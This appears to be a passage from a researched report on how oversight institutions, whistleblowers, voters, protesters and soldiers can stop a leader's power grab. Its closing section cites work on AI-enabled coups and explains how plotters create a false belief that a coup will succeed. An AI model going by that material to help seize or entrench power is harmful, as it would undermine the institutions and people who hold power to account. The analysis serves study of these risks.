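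Newer figures look slightly better. According to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*, the Office of Professional Responsibility had 18 staff in fiscal 2026, opened ten full investigations and completed nine, finding misconduct in all nine. Complaints had risen to 2,081. The department's new inspector general, Don Berthiaume, provided the figures and warned that too few staff would put oversight at risk. Berthiaume had spent ten years as a career investigator in the inspector general's office, so Trump has not filled every post with a political ally.

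Critics and defenders of the dismissals disagree about whether the old system deserved protection. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, says that Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined, in several cases soon after critical reports. Republicans in Congress reply that the inspectors general policed themselves badly, and some evidence supports them. The council's Integrity Committee, which investigates complaints against inspectors general, took up 460 cases from 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, according to Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (*Inspectors General Integrity Committee*, 2026). The House Oversight Committee (2026) counted five completed investigations in that period, none finished within the legal limit of 150 days.

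That is a good argument for reforming the council but a weaker defence of the firings, because a president who thought particular inspectors general had performed badly could have given Congress the case-specific reasons the law requires.

### Delay in the intelligence agencies

Exact figures on how long investigations take are rare. Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, gave some to a House committee in June. Christopher Fox is the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, and he described three cases:

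- In June 2021 a contractor searched the security files of 159 people without permission. Fox's office waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before its first interview, and removing the contractor took another 15 months.
- In February 2023 the office learned that an employee had bought illegal gun parts from a Chinese company. The Justice Department took 19 months to decline to prosecute, while the employee kept both job and security clearance.
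- In March 2021 the office opened a case about a former senior official who was trying to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Investigators first interviewed the official in December 2024, 45 months later.

Fox blames agencies' control over access to their own records and his office's lack of law-enforcement powers, including the power to compel testimony. The illustrative model of a power grab assumed a response time of six months, but two of these cases took far longer than that just to reach a first interview.

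Fox chose the examples to support a bill that would give him more power, and investigators might move faster if they suspected a plot to seize the government. But the channel for urgent complaints has problems too. Fox has 14 days to judge whether such a complaint is credible. In January 2026 he received one about another agency's conduct. Eight days after starting a review of the same matter, that agency's inspector general claimed to know of no relevant documents. When Fox's 14 days ran out, he was not confident he had the evidence he needed. Legis1, a legislative news service, reports that a whistleblower complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, took nine months to reach congressional leaders.

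### Legislatures

Legislators cannot watch every agency, so they have to choose where to look. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of what agencies do, through hearings, reports and inspections, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions, complain and go to court, and then respond when someone raises the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress appeared to neglect oversight because people were looking only for patrols. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, which take less of their time and let them take credit for helping people who complain.

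Fire-alarm oversight works well when victims know what has happened to them. A business that loses a licence will complain, but people under secret surveillance usually can't. In such cases Congress depends on insiders and inspectors general to raise the alarm, which is one reason the changes at Mason's office matter. Her predecessors gave the veterans committees a week's notice of coming reports and offered briefings on the non-routine ones. Mason briefs the committees only on request and only when a report comes out.

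Legislators must also want to respond. James Madison expected members of each branch to defend its powers against the others. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that political parties changed this. A senator's career depends much more on her party than on the standing of the Senate, so she has little reason to weaken a president from her own party. The branches therefore check each other strongly only when different parties control them. Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the opposition stronger rights. In Germany, for example, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry.

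Investigations can hurt a president even when Congress passes no law. Using data from 1953 to 2006, Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler estimated that 20 additional days of investigative hearings in a month lowered the president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points. Hearings also reduced approval in their survey experiments, which suggests that the pattern isn't just a result of Congress investigating presidents who are already losing support. A loss of that size could matter to a president who needs votes in Congress or faces a close election, but it seems far too small to deter one who expects to escape elections altogether. The House also investigates much more when the opposition controls it, so a president whose party holds both chambers can expect fewer hearings.

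But party loyalty has limits. In 2026 Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, agreed to set aside $1.8 billion to compensate Trump allies who claimed that the government had mistreated them. Republican opposition to the fund stalled his bid to become attorney general, Reuters reported. He formally rescinded the fund in August and had the job by November. Because Blanche needed their votes, Republican senators could put pressure on him without winning a lawsuit or waiting for an investigation. They would have had less leverage if he had been content to remain acting attorney general.

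### Courts

Federal judges hold office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and they can order officials to act or to stop acting. Their orders can come quickly. In February 2025 a group of intelligence officers sued because they expected to lose their jobs over past diversity work, and a judge blocked the dismissals the following month. In July 2026 an appeals court agreed that the agencies had to follow their own rules on reassignment and appeal, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*.

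Other cases take so long that delay determines much of the outcome. Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025. A district judge blocked the dismissal in July, the Supreme Court let it take effect in September, and the Court upheld it the following June, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner*. Even if Slaughter had won, she would have spent most of the 15 months between her firing and the final ruling out of office.

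Judges also depend on officials to obey their orders. A judge can hold an official in contempt, but the marshals who would enforce the contempt order belong to the Justice Department. Reuters reports that federal judges have accused the department's lawyers of making false statements and failing to comply with court orders. Department officials dispute many of these findings and accuse the courts of political hostility. Department policy requires its lawyers to report such findings to the Office of Professional Responsibility, so weakening that office also reduces the consequences of judicial criticism.

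Courts can restrain a government more effectively when it needs a ruling from them. Prosecutors cannot convict anyone unless a judge lets the case proceed. CBS News reports that an indictment of James Comey, a former FBI director and opponent of Trump, was dismissed, and that a judge ruled that the prosecution of Kilmar Abrego Garcia was vindictive. The need to get a case past a judge protects people from prison more than from harassment. Comey has faced at least three criminal investigations since 2025, and he had to answer them whether or not prosecutors could win.

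### Immunity and the power to dismiss

Courts can also reduce the checks on a president. *Trump v. United States* (2024) arose from the prosecution of Trump for trying to overturn the 2020 election. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a former president has absolute immunity for using powers that belong to the president alone, such as issuing pardons. For other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge poses no danger of intruding on the executive's authority and functions. He has no immunity for unofficial acts, but prosecutors who charge him for those acts generally cannot use immune official acts as evidence.

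The majority argued that presidents who feared prosecution by their successors would hesitate to act when the country needed them to. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that the ruling would protect a president who organised a military coup to stay in power. The majority dismissed such examples as extreme hypotheticals. Lower courts have yet to settle which acts count as official. Delay can also end a prosecution. Prosecutors charged Trump in August 2023, but the immunity appeal prevented the trial planned for March 2024, and they dropped the case after he won the election that November.

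The ruling reduces the sanction a president can expect for abuses he commits through his office. It might also give a president who has broken the law less reason to try to stay in power, by making it safer to leave. But the immunity does not depend on his leaving on time, so it may also cover official acts he uses to stay. His subordinates have no such immunity, though he can pardon them for federal crimes.

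Since 1935, Supreme Court precedent had let Congress protect members of certain commissions from dismissal without good cause. In June 2026, the Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president, who must therefore be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it for him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions without cause. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, however, the Court upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history.

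It is still unclear how far down the ranks of government the ruling applies. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was "exceptionally broad" and that the majority made no exception for civil service protections. Lower courts may read it more narrowly. In October 2026, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge* that a federal judge had rejected the administration's claim that the president's constitutional powers let it fire civil servants despite those protections.

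*Slaughter* probably also prevents Congress from restricting the dismissal of inspectors general to cases of misconduct, because they too work within the executive branch. Congress can still take powers back from an agency, require a minimum number of commissioners for a decision or refuse to confirm nominees, according to the Congressional Research Service. Taking powers back would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers, because a president is likely to veto a bill that reduces his own authority.

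Congress can also rely on overseers outside the executive branch, such as the Government Accountability Office. The head of the office serves a 15-year term, and the president alone cannot fire him. This protects his job, but it does not ensure that agencies give his office information. NOTUS reported that some agencies ignore the office's inquiries if Democrats requested them. An employee later told NOTUS that the office had not started some reviews because they "were not going to go anywhere".

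### Does oversight hamper capable government?

The case for a president's power to dismiss officials rests partly on accountability, because voters can't tell whom to blame if several independent people share power. Writing for a libertarian law firm, Caruso (2026) says in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that the officials protected from dismissal had "no meaningful check on their power". Oversight can also waste officials' time and make them too cautious, as the spending cuts by audited Brazilian mayors suggest.

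This argument is most persuasive for bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose members can make rules and bring cases that an elected president opposes. An inspector general cannot make policy or block a decision. To hold the president accountable, voters need to know what his officials have done, and much of that information comes from inspectors general, whom he would be free to dismiss. Congress can set deadlines and cut duplicate reviews without letting department heads influence the findings.

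Weak oversight can make government less capable. An intelligence agency has good reason to want a quick decision about an employee who buys illegal gun parts from abroad, but Fox's office could not provide one.

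## How often do journalists and insiders expose abuse?

Overseers often learn of an abuse from someone else. An inspector general might hear about it from a clerk in the department, or a prosecutor might read about it in a newspaper. How quickly overseers find out therefore depends a good deal on people who have no duty to tell them. Researchers have measured this best in companies, where frauds are numerous and often lead to lawsuits that leave a public record.

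### Who finds fraud in companies

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. They started from shareholders' class-action suits, discarded those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who had set off the exposure. The source they identified was often not the person who became famous for exposing the fraud. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

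In 152 of the cases, the exposure came from someone other than the company's board or management. The table shows the main groups responsible for these exposures and, where Dyck and colleagues could trace it, what happened to the people who spoke up.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 82% of those named reported losing their job or having their duties changed |
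| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | Not traceable |
| Financial analysts | about 14% | No more promotions than silent colleagues, but fewer demotions |
| Journalists | 13% | More promotions and fewer demotions than comparable colleagues |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Not traceable |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Half lost the client within about a year |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator | 7% | Not examined |

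Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes catching this kind of fraud, together found fewer than one in five cases. Employees and industry regulators did better, probably because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the journalists' share rose to 24 per cent. A scoop can make a reporter's career, but rarely when the company is small. The *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times* broke the story in 10 of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers exposed.

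Most frauds are much smaller and never reach a newspaper. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey of its members, covers 2,402 cases they investigated, from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. Tips revealed 43 per cent of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits did. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. The media learned of about 1 per cent of the frauds.

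The median fraud in the survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median rose with the offender's rank, from 8 months for ordinary employees to 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Senior people can override controls, and their subordinates have more to fear from reporting them.

The earlier illustrative model of a power grab assumed a detection rate of 10 per cent a month. If discovery is equally likely in every month, the median of 23 months implies a rate of about 3 per cent. With a consolidation time of 12 months and a response time of 6, this lower rate reduces the chance of stopping the grab from 45 to 17 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because a power grab may be harder to hide than fraud. It could also be lower, because the survey includes only frauds that investigators eventually caught.

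### How much fraud nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud stays hidden by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of America's large listed companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Reporters and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar fraud.

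If fraud was equally common at Andersen's clients and at other companies before the scandal, any difference in how much emerged afterwards would come from the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients. As a hypothetical example, if old frauds surfaced at 3 per cent of those clients and at 1 per cent of other companies, ordinary scrutiny would find at most a third of all fraud, because even the extra scrutiny presumably missed some.

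The actual estimate of the share of fraud that gets exposed was also one-third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. Dyck and colleagues divide the rate of exposed fraud by this share and estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

The method fails if Andersen was a worse auditor than its rivals, because its clients would then have had more fraud to find. Earlier studies that compared similar companies found no such difference. "Fraud" is also defined more loosely here than in court, since nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. With other measures of misconduct, the share detected ranges from 29 to 52 per cent.

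An executive who commits fraud has perhaps a one in three chance of being exposed. The chance may be lower for officials who abuse their power. Short sellers and plaintiffs' lawyers look for corporate fraud because they can make money from finding it, but a ministry has no shares for short sellers to bet against.

### What local newspapers do

Newspapers can affect politicians' behaviour without exposing any wrongdoing, if politicians work harder when they expect coverage. Comparing politicians who get a lot of press with those who get little is a poor way to test this, because energetic politicians attract reporters. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) avoids this problem by using the match between newspaper markets and congressional districts. A newspaper writes more about a representative when a larger share of its readers live in that representative's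 district. How well a market matches a district is largely unrelated to the politician's quality.

Where the match was poor, voters were less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to rate them. The representatives also did less for their constituents, and testified less often at congressional hearings, for example. *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) used the same kind of overlap to study 49 state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. Legislators with more coverage did more constituency work and stayed closer to the views of their district's median voter. Coverage also increased incumbents' electoral advantage, which may be a fair reward for better work but makes them harder to remove.

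Neither study measured abuse of power, but research on newspaper closures comes closer. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, found that after a local newspaper closed, the area's municipalities eventually paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow. Lenders apparently expected local government to become less efficient, and there were signs that it did, such as higher public payrolls. Matherly and Greenwood (2024), in *No News Is Bad News*, found that federal corruption charges rose by about 7 per cent after a district lost a major newspaper. Prosecutors could have become more diligent, but losing a newspaper is unlikely to help them find cases, so corruption probably increased. If the closures also left some of it undiscovered, the true increase was larger.

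Even when someone uncovers a scandal, fewer people may now hear about it. Hayes's *The Local News Crisis and Political Scandal*, which covers 1990 to 2022, found that local newspapers now give scandals involving state politicians and members of Congress about a quarter of the coverage they once did. Hayes links the fall directly to newsroom cuts. Media coverage also matters for official oversight. Brazil's audits had more effect where a local radio station could report the findings. Governments can also pay the media not to report abuse, as Peru's intelligence chief did by bribing the owners of television channels.

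### Fifteen years of COINTELPRO

Reporters and voters can't respond to abuse they don't know about. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran secret programmes, known as COINTELPRO, to disrupt American political organisations. It first targeted the Communist Party, and later added the Ku Klux Klan, black civil rights and nationalist groups, and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and spread false rumours that members were informers. Many victims didn't know the government was responsible, so they didn't alert Congress.

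No insider made the programme public in those 15 years. On 8 March 1971, a small group of antiwar activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole its files. They sent copies to newspapers and members of Congress, and the *Washington Post* published a story about them later that month, although the attorney general had asked it not to. One of the stolen documents included the word COINTELPRO without explaining it. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, formally ended the programme in April.

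Exposure was slow even after that. Carl Stern, a reporter for the broadcaster NBC, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, to find out what "COINTELPRO" meant. He received the first documents in December 1973. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies, with the power to demand files and testimony. The committee published a detailed account in 1976, in which it counted more than 2,000 separate COINTELPRO actions.

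Discovery thus took 15 years and depended on a crime. The programme officially stopped within weeks of being exposed, though the FBI may have acted mainly to prevent further leaks. Hoover never faced any sanction. He died in 1972, still director, before Stern or the Church Committee had obtained the records. The committee's investigation led to lasting reforms that restrained his successors, including permanent intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress.

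### How many people can keep a secret?

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, proposed a simple model of how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out long ago. His model also applies to real plots. Let p be the chance that any one insider reveals the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and N the number of insiders. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

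φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as a constant yearly rate of exposure, so the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

He estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time each came out. The US National Security Agency had about 30,000 staff, and its internet surveillance programme PRISM had run for about six years when the contractor Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. This gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same figure. The third case, faulty forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, involved about 500 people over six years and gives 245 in a million.

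The table applies the lowest and the highest of these estimates to groups of different sizes.

| Insiders | Lowest p: one year | Lowest p: ten years | Highest p: one year | Highest p: ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 11% | 68% | 63% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 1.2% | 11% | 41% | 99% |
| 300 | 0.12% | 1.2% | 7% | 51% |

At the lowest rate, a leader who needs 300 accomplices instead of 30,000 cuts the yearly risk of a leak by a factor of about 90. Even with 30,000 accomplices, the risk would do little to deter a leader who moves fast. It would be 11 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent a month, which is a tenth of the detection rate assumed in the illustrative model.

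The 11 per cent only restates how Grimes fitted the model to the PRISM case, so it is not a tested prediction. The headcount in that case is also far too high. Most of the agency's employees knew nothing about PRISM, so those who did know must have been more likely to leak than 4 in a million. Grimes chose the high number deliberately, to show that large hoaxes would fail even if secrecy were made to look as easy as possible. Anyone worried about real plots needs to avoid overestimating the chance of a leak, but his sample contains only secrets that came out. Including plots that stayed hidden would lower the estimate of p, but nobody can count them. Grimes acknowledges this bias but expects his inflated headcounts to outweigh it.

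p is so uncertain that the model is little help in predicting whether a programme like COINTELPRO would leak. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in the FBI knew of COINTELPRO. The chance of a leak over 15 years would be 6 per cent at the lowest rate and 96 per cent at the highest.

The mathematics also has faults. The formula treats φ, a probability that can't exceed one, as a rate, which can. This caps the chance of exposure within a year at 63 per cent, even if a million people know, though it hardly affects small groups. In the original paper, the calculated chance that the secret has come out also starts to fall as conspirators die, although a secret that is out cannot become secret again. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk from year to year.

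The most doubtful assumption for a power grab is that insiders are interchangeable and act independently. A leader picks accomplices for their loyalty and tells each as little as possible, so 300 chosen people may be much less likely to expose the plot than 300 random ones. But once one official resigns publicly, silent colleagues may follow, and the risk of exposure then rises faster than in the model.

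Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but two of his own cases suggest otherwise. Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist at the FBI laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the lab's methods, and they ignored him for years. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for decades. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the health service, objected internally from the mid-1960s, but the study stopped only after he took the story to a journalist and the Associated Press published it in 1972.

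### What makes insiders speak

Few frauds are possible without several employees knowing, yet most of those employees say nothing, perhaps because of what happens to those who speak up. In the 27 cases that Dyck and colleagues attribute to employees, roughly four in ten whistleblowers hid their identity. The 82 per cent in the table above appears to refer to 14 of the 17 who were willing to be named. Some moved to another town to escape harassment, and many said they would not do it again. The whistleblowers had presumably expected the consequences to be bearable, so the employees who stayed silent may have had even more to lose.

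The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection had any effect, but their data end in 2004, so it had little time to work. Lawmakers have recently extended similar protection to staff at some AI companies. However, compensation that a court awards several years later can't restore a whistleblower's career if nobody in her industry will hire her.

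Financial rewards seem to work better. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals that a company has cheated the US government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such suits are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained when they allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry is, and healthcare did not have a higher share of frivolous suits. Successful whistleblowers received $46.7 million on average, but that figure is based on only three settled cases, and such suits can take five to ten years.

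Dyck and colleagues recommended extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. Congress did something similar in 2010, when it told the SEC to pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the larger penalties it collects. Rewarding people for exposing an abuse of power is harder. A clerk who reveals that a minister is spying on the opposition recovers no money for the treasury, so there is no sum to give her a share of. A legislature could offer a fixed reward, but the government she had embarrassed might decide whether she had earned it.

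An insider also needs someone to tell. In ACFE's survey, whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or other formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who may be involved in the fraud or prefer not to know. Organisations with formal channels detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months in those without, though some of that difference probably comes from other controls that careful organisations also have. A formal channel is not much use if the accused controls it. Whitehurst sent his letters to the same institution whose work he was criticising, while Buxtun got results by going outside his own.

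Finally, insiders are more likely to speak when they can point to a broken rule. Of the 17 named employees, about six seem to have come forward partly to avoid legal liability, which makes sense only if they knew the conduct was illegal. False accounts break a definite rule, and an accountant can recognise them. Hardly any of the doctors who read about Tuskegee in their journals objected, though the articles gave them the facts. Similarly, an official who watches a government weaken the courts through formally lawful steps may be alarmed by all of them and still have no violation to report.

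## When do voters, protesters and soldiers stop a leader?

A president who tries to abuse his power needs clerks to count ballots, police officers to clear squares and soldiers to hold television stations. He also needs millions of other people to keep working and paying taxes. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, he fails, even when auditors and judges could not stop him. But a person who refuses alone usually achieves nothing and suffers for it.

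### The coordination problem

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In his model, a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups, and only a joint challenge by both can reverse the violation. A group loses something by challenging him, so the group he has left alone is tempted to stay out. It will help only if it believes that the ruler will turn on it next and that the other group won't come to its aid if it does nothing now.

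The same problem arises among individuals. Suppose a mayor cancels an election and all 100 adults in the town object. He will give in if at least 40 of them march on the town hall. Anyone who joins a successful march gains 1 unit, in pride and the respect of neighbours. Anyone who joins a failed one loses 4, perhaps by losing a job. Staying at home counts as zero. If q is the chance that the march succeeds, joining is worthwhile when

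q × 1 > (1 − q) × 4

so each person must be more than 80 per cent sure of success. If people expect each of their neighbours to join with a probability of 45 per cent, the chance that at least 39 of the other 99 turn up is about 89 per cent, and everyone marches. If they expect 35 per cent, the chance is only about 21 per cent, and everyone stays at home. The townspeople dislike the cancellation equally in both cases. If the mayor raises the loss from 4 to 9, each person needs to be 90 per cent sure, and even the more hopeful town stays at home.

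To resist a leader together, people need a signal that everyone sees and that everyone knows the others have seen. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that elections provide one. With most abuses, each citizen knows how the government has treated her but not how it has treated strangers. A few protesters can't spread the news if the police remove them before anyone notices. In Fearon's 2006 draft of the paper, citizens who face both obstacles get nothing from the ruler in any peaceful equilibrium. But when elections are always held on a known date, everyone learns at once if the ruler cancels one. If he holds it, each dissatisfied voter learns from the count how many others there are.

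The threat of rebellion deters a ruler only if people have enough to lose. In Fearon's model, citizens will protest only if the old arrangement gave them enough to be worth restoring, so the poorest may have no reason to defend it. In the model, if any k citizens can depose a ruler, he can share the wealth with one organised group of that size and leave everyone else with nothing. The smaller k is, the more each member of the favoured group can get. Fearon compares this to dictatorships that depend on the army and a few large landowners.

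These models help explain why a population can tolerate a ruler for decades and then fill the streets within a week. They are much less useful for predicting when this will happen, because nobody, including the ruler, can observe what millions of people expect of one another. Not knowing when protests will break out may itself deter a cautious ruler from abusing power.

### How many voters punish undemocratic conduct?

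Voting largely avoids the coordination problem, because casting a secret ballot takes little effort and doesn't require bravery. But it works only if enough people will vote against their own side to protect the rules.

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested whether voters punish candidates for undemocratic positions, using a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans. Each respondent made 16 choices between pairs of fictional candidates for a state legislature, who differed in age, profession, party, policies and other attributes. In some contests, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or saying the governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. Graham and Svolik assigned the attributes at random, so any difference in support between otherwise similar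 candidates must come from the undemocratic position.

Taking such a position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. But many of the random contests combined parties and policies in ways that seldom occur in real elections, and in contests that resembled real ones the loss was only 3.5 percentage points. Only about 13 per cent of respondents punished a candidate of their own party when that meant voting for the other party. Republicans and Democrats were equally lenient towards their own side.

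When Graham and Svolik asked the same people a few weeks earlier, the vast majority recognised these practices as undemocratic, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. They cared more about other things, and even punished candidates more for underpaying tax or having an affair than for acting undemocratically.

The study's formal model shows why polarisation weakens the voters' check. A voter likes a candidate less the further the candidate's policy is from her own, and deducts a further penalty, δ, if the candidate is undemocratic. Let α be the weight she gives to policy and D the distance between the two candidates' platforms. With a single policy issue, the voters who always choose the more democratic candidate occupy a stretch of the policy scale whose length is

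δ / (α × D)

If the candidates move twice as far apart, this stretch halves, even if voters care about democracy as much as before. The survey fits this prediction. Graham and Svolik estimate that an undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points if every voter saw little difference between the candidates' policies. Among voters with the strongest policy preferences, the loss would be 3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

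A real election gave a similar result. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted the next day in the same precincts. Moderate precincts turned against him, but strongly partisan ones did not.

Other experiments have found the same combination of disapproval and loyalty. One project, run by the German political foundation FES with Svolik, surveyed 10,001 people in Germany, Poland, Sweden, Spain, Estonia, Ukraine and Serbia, according to the University of Oxford's *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization*. In Poland, taking an undemocratic position lost a candidate 9.2 per cent of the vote on average, but belonging to the voter's preferred party gained a candidate 29.2 per cent, according to FES's report of the same name. *In Europe,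 Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023) found that, across the seven countries, supporters of the illiberal right and people who don't vote were the most tolerant of undemocratic positions.

*Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?* (Frederiksen, 2022) found that undemocratic behaviour lost candidates support in the United States, Britain, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea. Competent candidates lost as much support for it as incompetent ones, but their competence won them votes that could offset the loss. *Young People Punish Undemocratic Behaviour Less Than Older People* (Frederiksen, 2023) found this age difference using data from ten countries. *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* (Scoggins, 2022) combined earlier experiments and warned that the average result, though reassuring, does not describe an important subset of contests.

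A loss of 3.5 points is enough to decide a close race, so it may deter a politician who expects a close race. It will do little to deter one in a safe seat, and it won't deter one who expects to gain more from the abuse than he loses, for example because closing polling stations will cost his opponent five points. The real loss could be smaller than in the experiments, because real candidates can deny or excuse what they did and the fictional ones couldn't. It could also be larger, because the violations in the experiments were fairly mild and voters might react more strongly to a leader who cancelled an election.

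### Protest

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Fifty-three per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mostly to the number of people who take part. Far more people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla army, and soldiers find it harder to shoot at a large crowd because it is likely to include their relatives and neighbours.

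Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. Activists often call this the 3.5 per cent rule, but Chenoweth has cautioned against treating it as a law and has since identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. Few campaigns get that large, and many smaller ones have succeeded. Turnout that high may also be a sign that the government has already lost most of its support, in which case reaching 3.5 per cent would not itself cause the government's defeat.

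Protest has become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. Average peak turnout in nonviolent campaigns had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth suggests that movements now rely too much on street demonstrations, which social media make easy to organise, and too little on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation that need preparation. Governments have also learned to divide and outlast protesters. Violent campaigns have become less successful too, so nonviolent ones still succeed more often.

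Critics doubt that nonviolence is what makes these campaigns succeed. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Kadivar and Ketchley, 2018) points out that most campaigns counted as nonviolent included some rioting or other unarmed violence. It also finds that riots were associated with political liberalisation across 103 non-democracies. People may also choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. The data also leave out movements that never attracted 1,000 people, so they overstate the chance that a new protest will bring down a government.

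The data also provide fairly little evidence of how well protest stops a new power grab. Most of the campaigns opposed governments that were already entrenched, and the average nonviolent campaign took about three years. In the illustrative model of a power grab, that would be too slow to stop anyone who could consolidate power in one year. Protesters can make a difference much sooner if they gather while soldiers are still deciding whom to obey.

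### Soldiers and officials

In February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won an election in the Philippines that he had visibly rigged, which gave his opponents the kind of public signal that Fearon describes. The defence minister and a senior general then rebelled with only a few hundred soldiers. Huge crowds surrounded the rebels' camps, and the troops Marcos sent with tanks refused to drive through the crowds. As more units changed sides, the rebels looked more likely to win, which encouraged others to join them. Marcos flew to Hawaii four days after the mutiny began.

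Soldiers face the same problem as the townspeople in the example, with much more at stake. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds by making officers believe it will succeed. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research institute Forethought, explains the argument in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Hardly any officer wants to fight his fellow soldiers, so most try to end up on the winning side. Before a coup, an officer who hates the government still obeys it, because he expects his colleagues to arrest him if he doesn't.

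Plotters try to reverse that expectation. They seize a radio station and announce that the government has fallen and that the senior generals support them. They keep their claims believable and occupy important buildings to make them more so. Some call the commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because those who preferred it would never learn that they were the majority.

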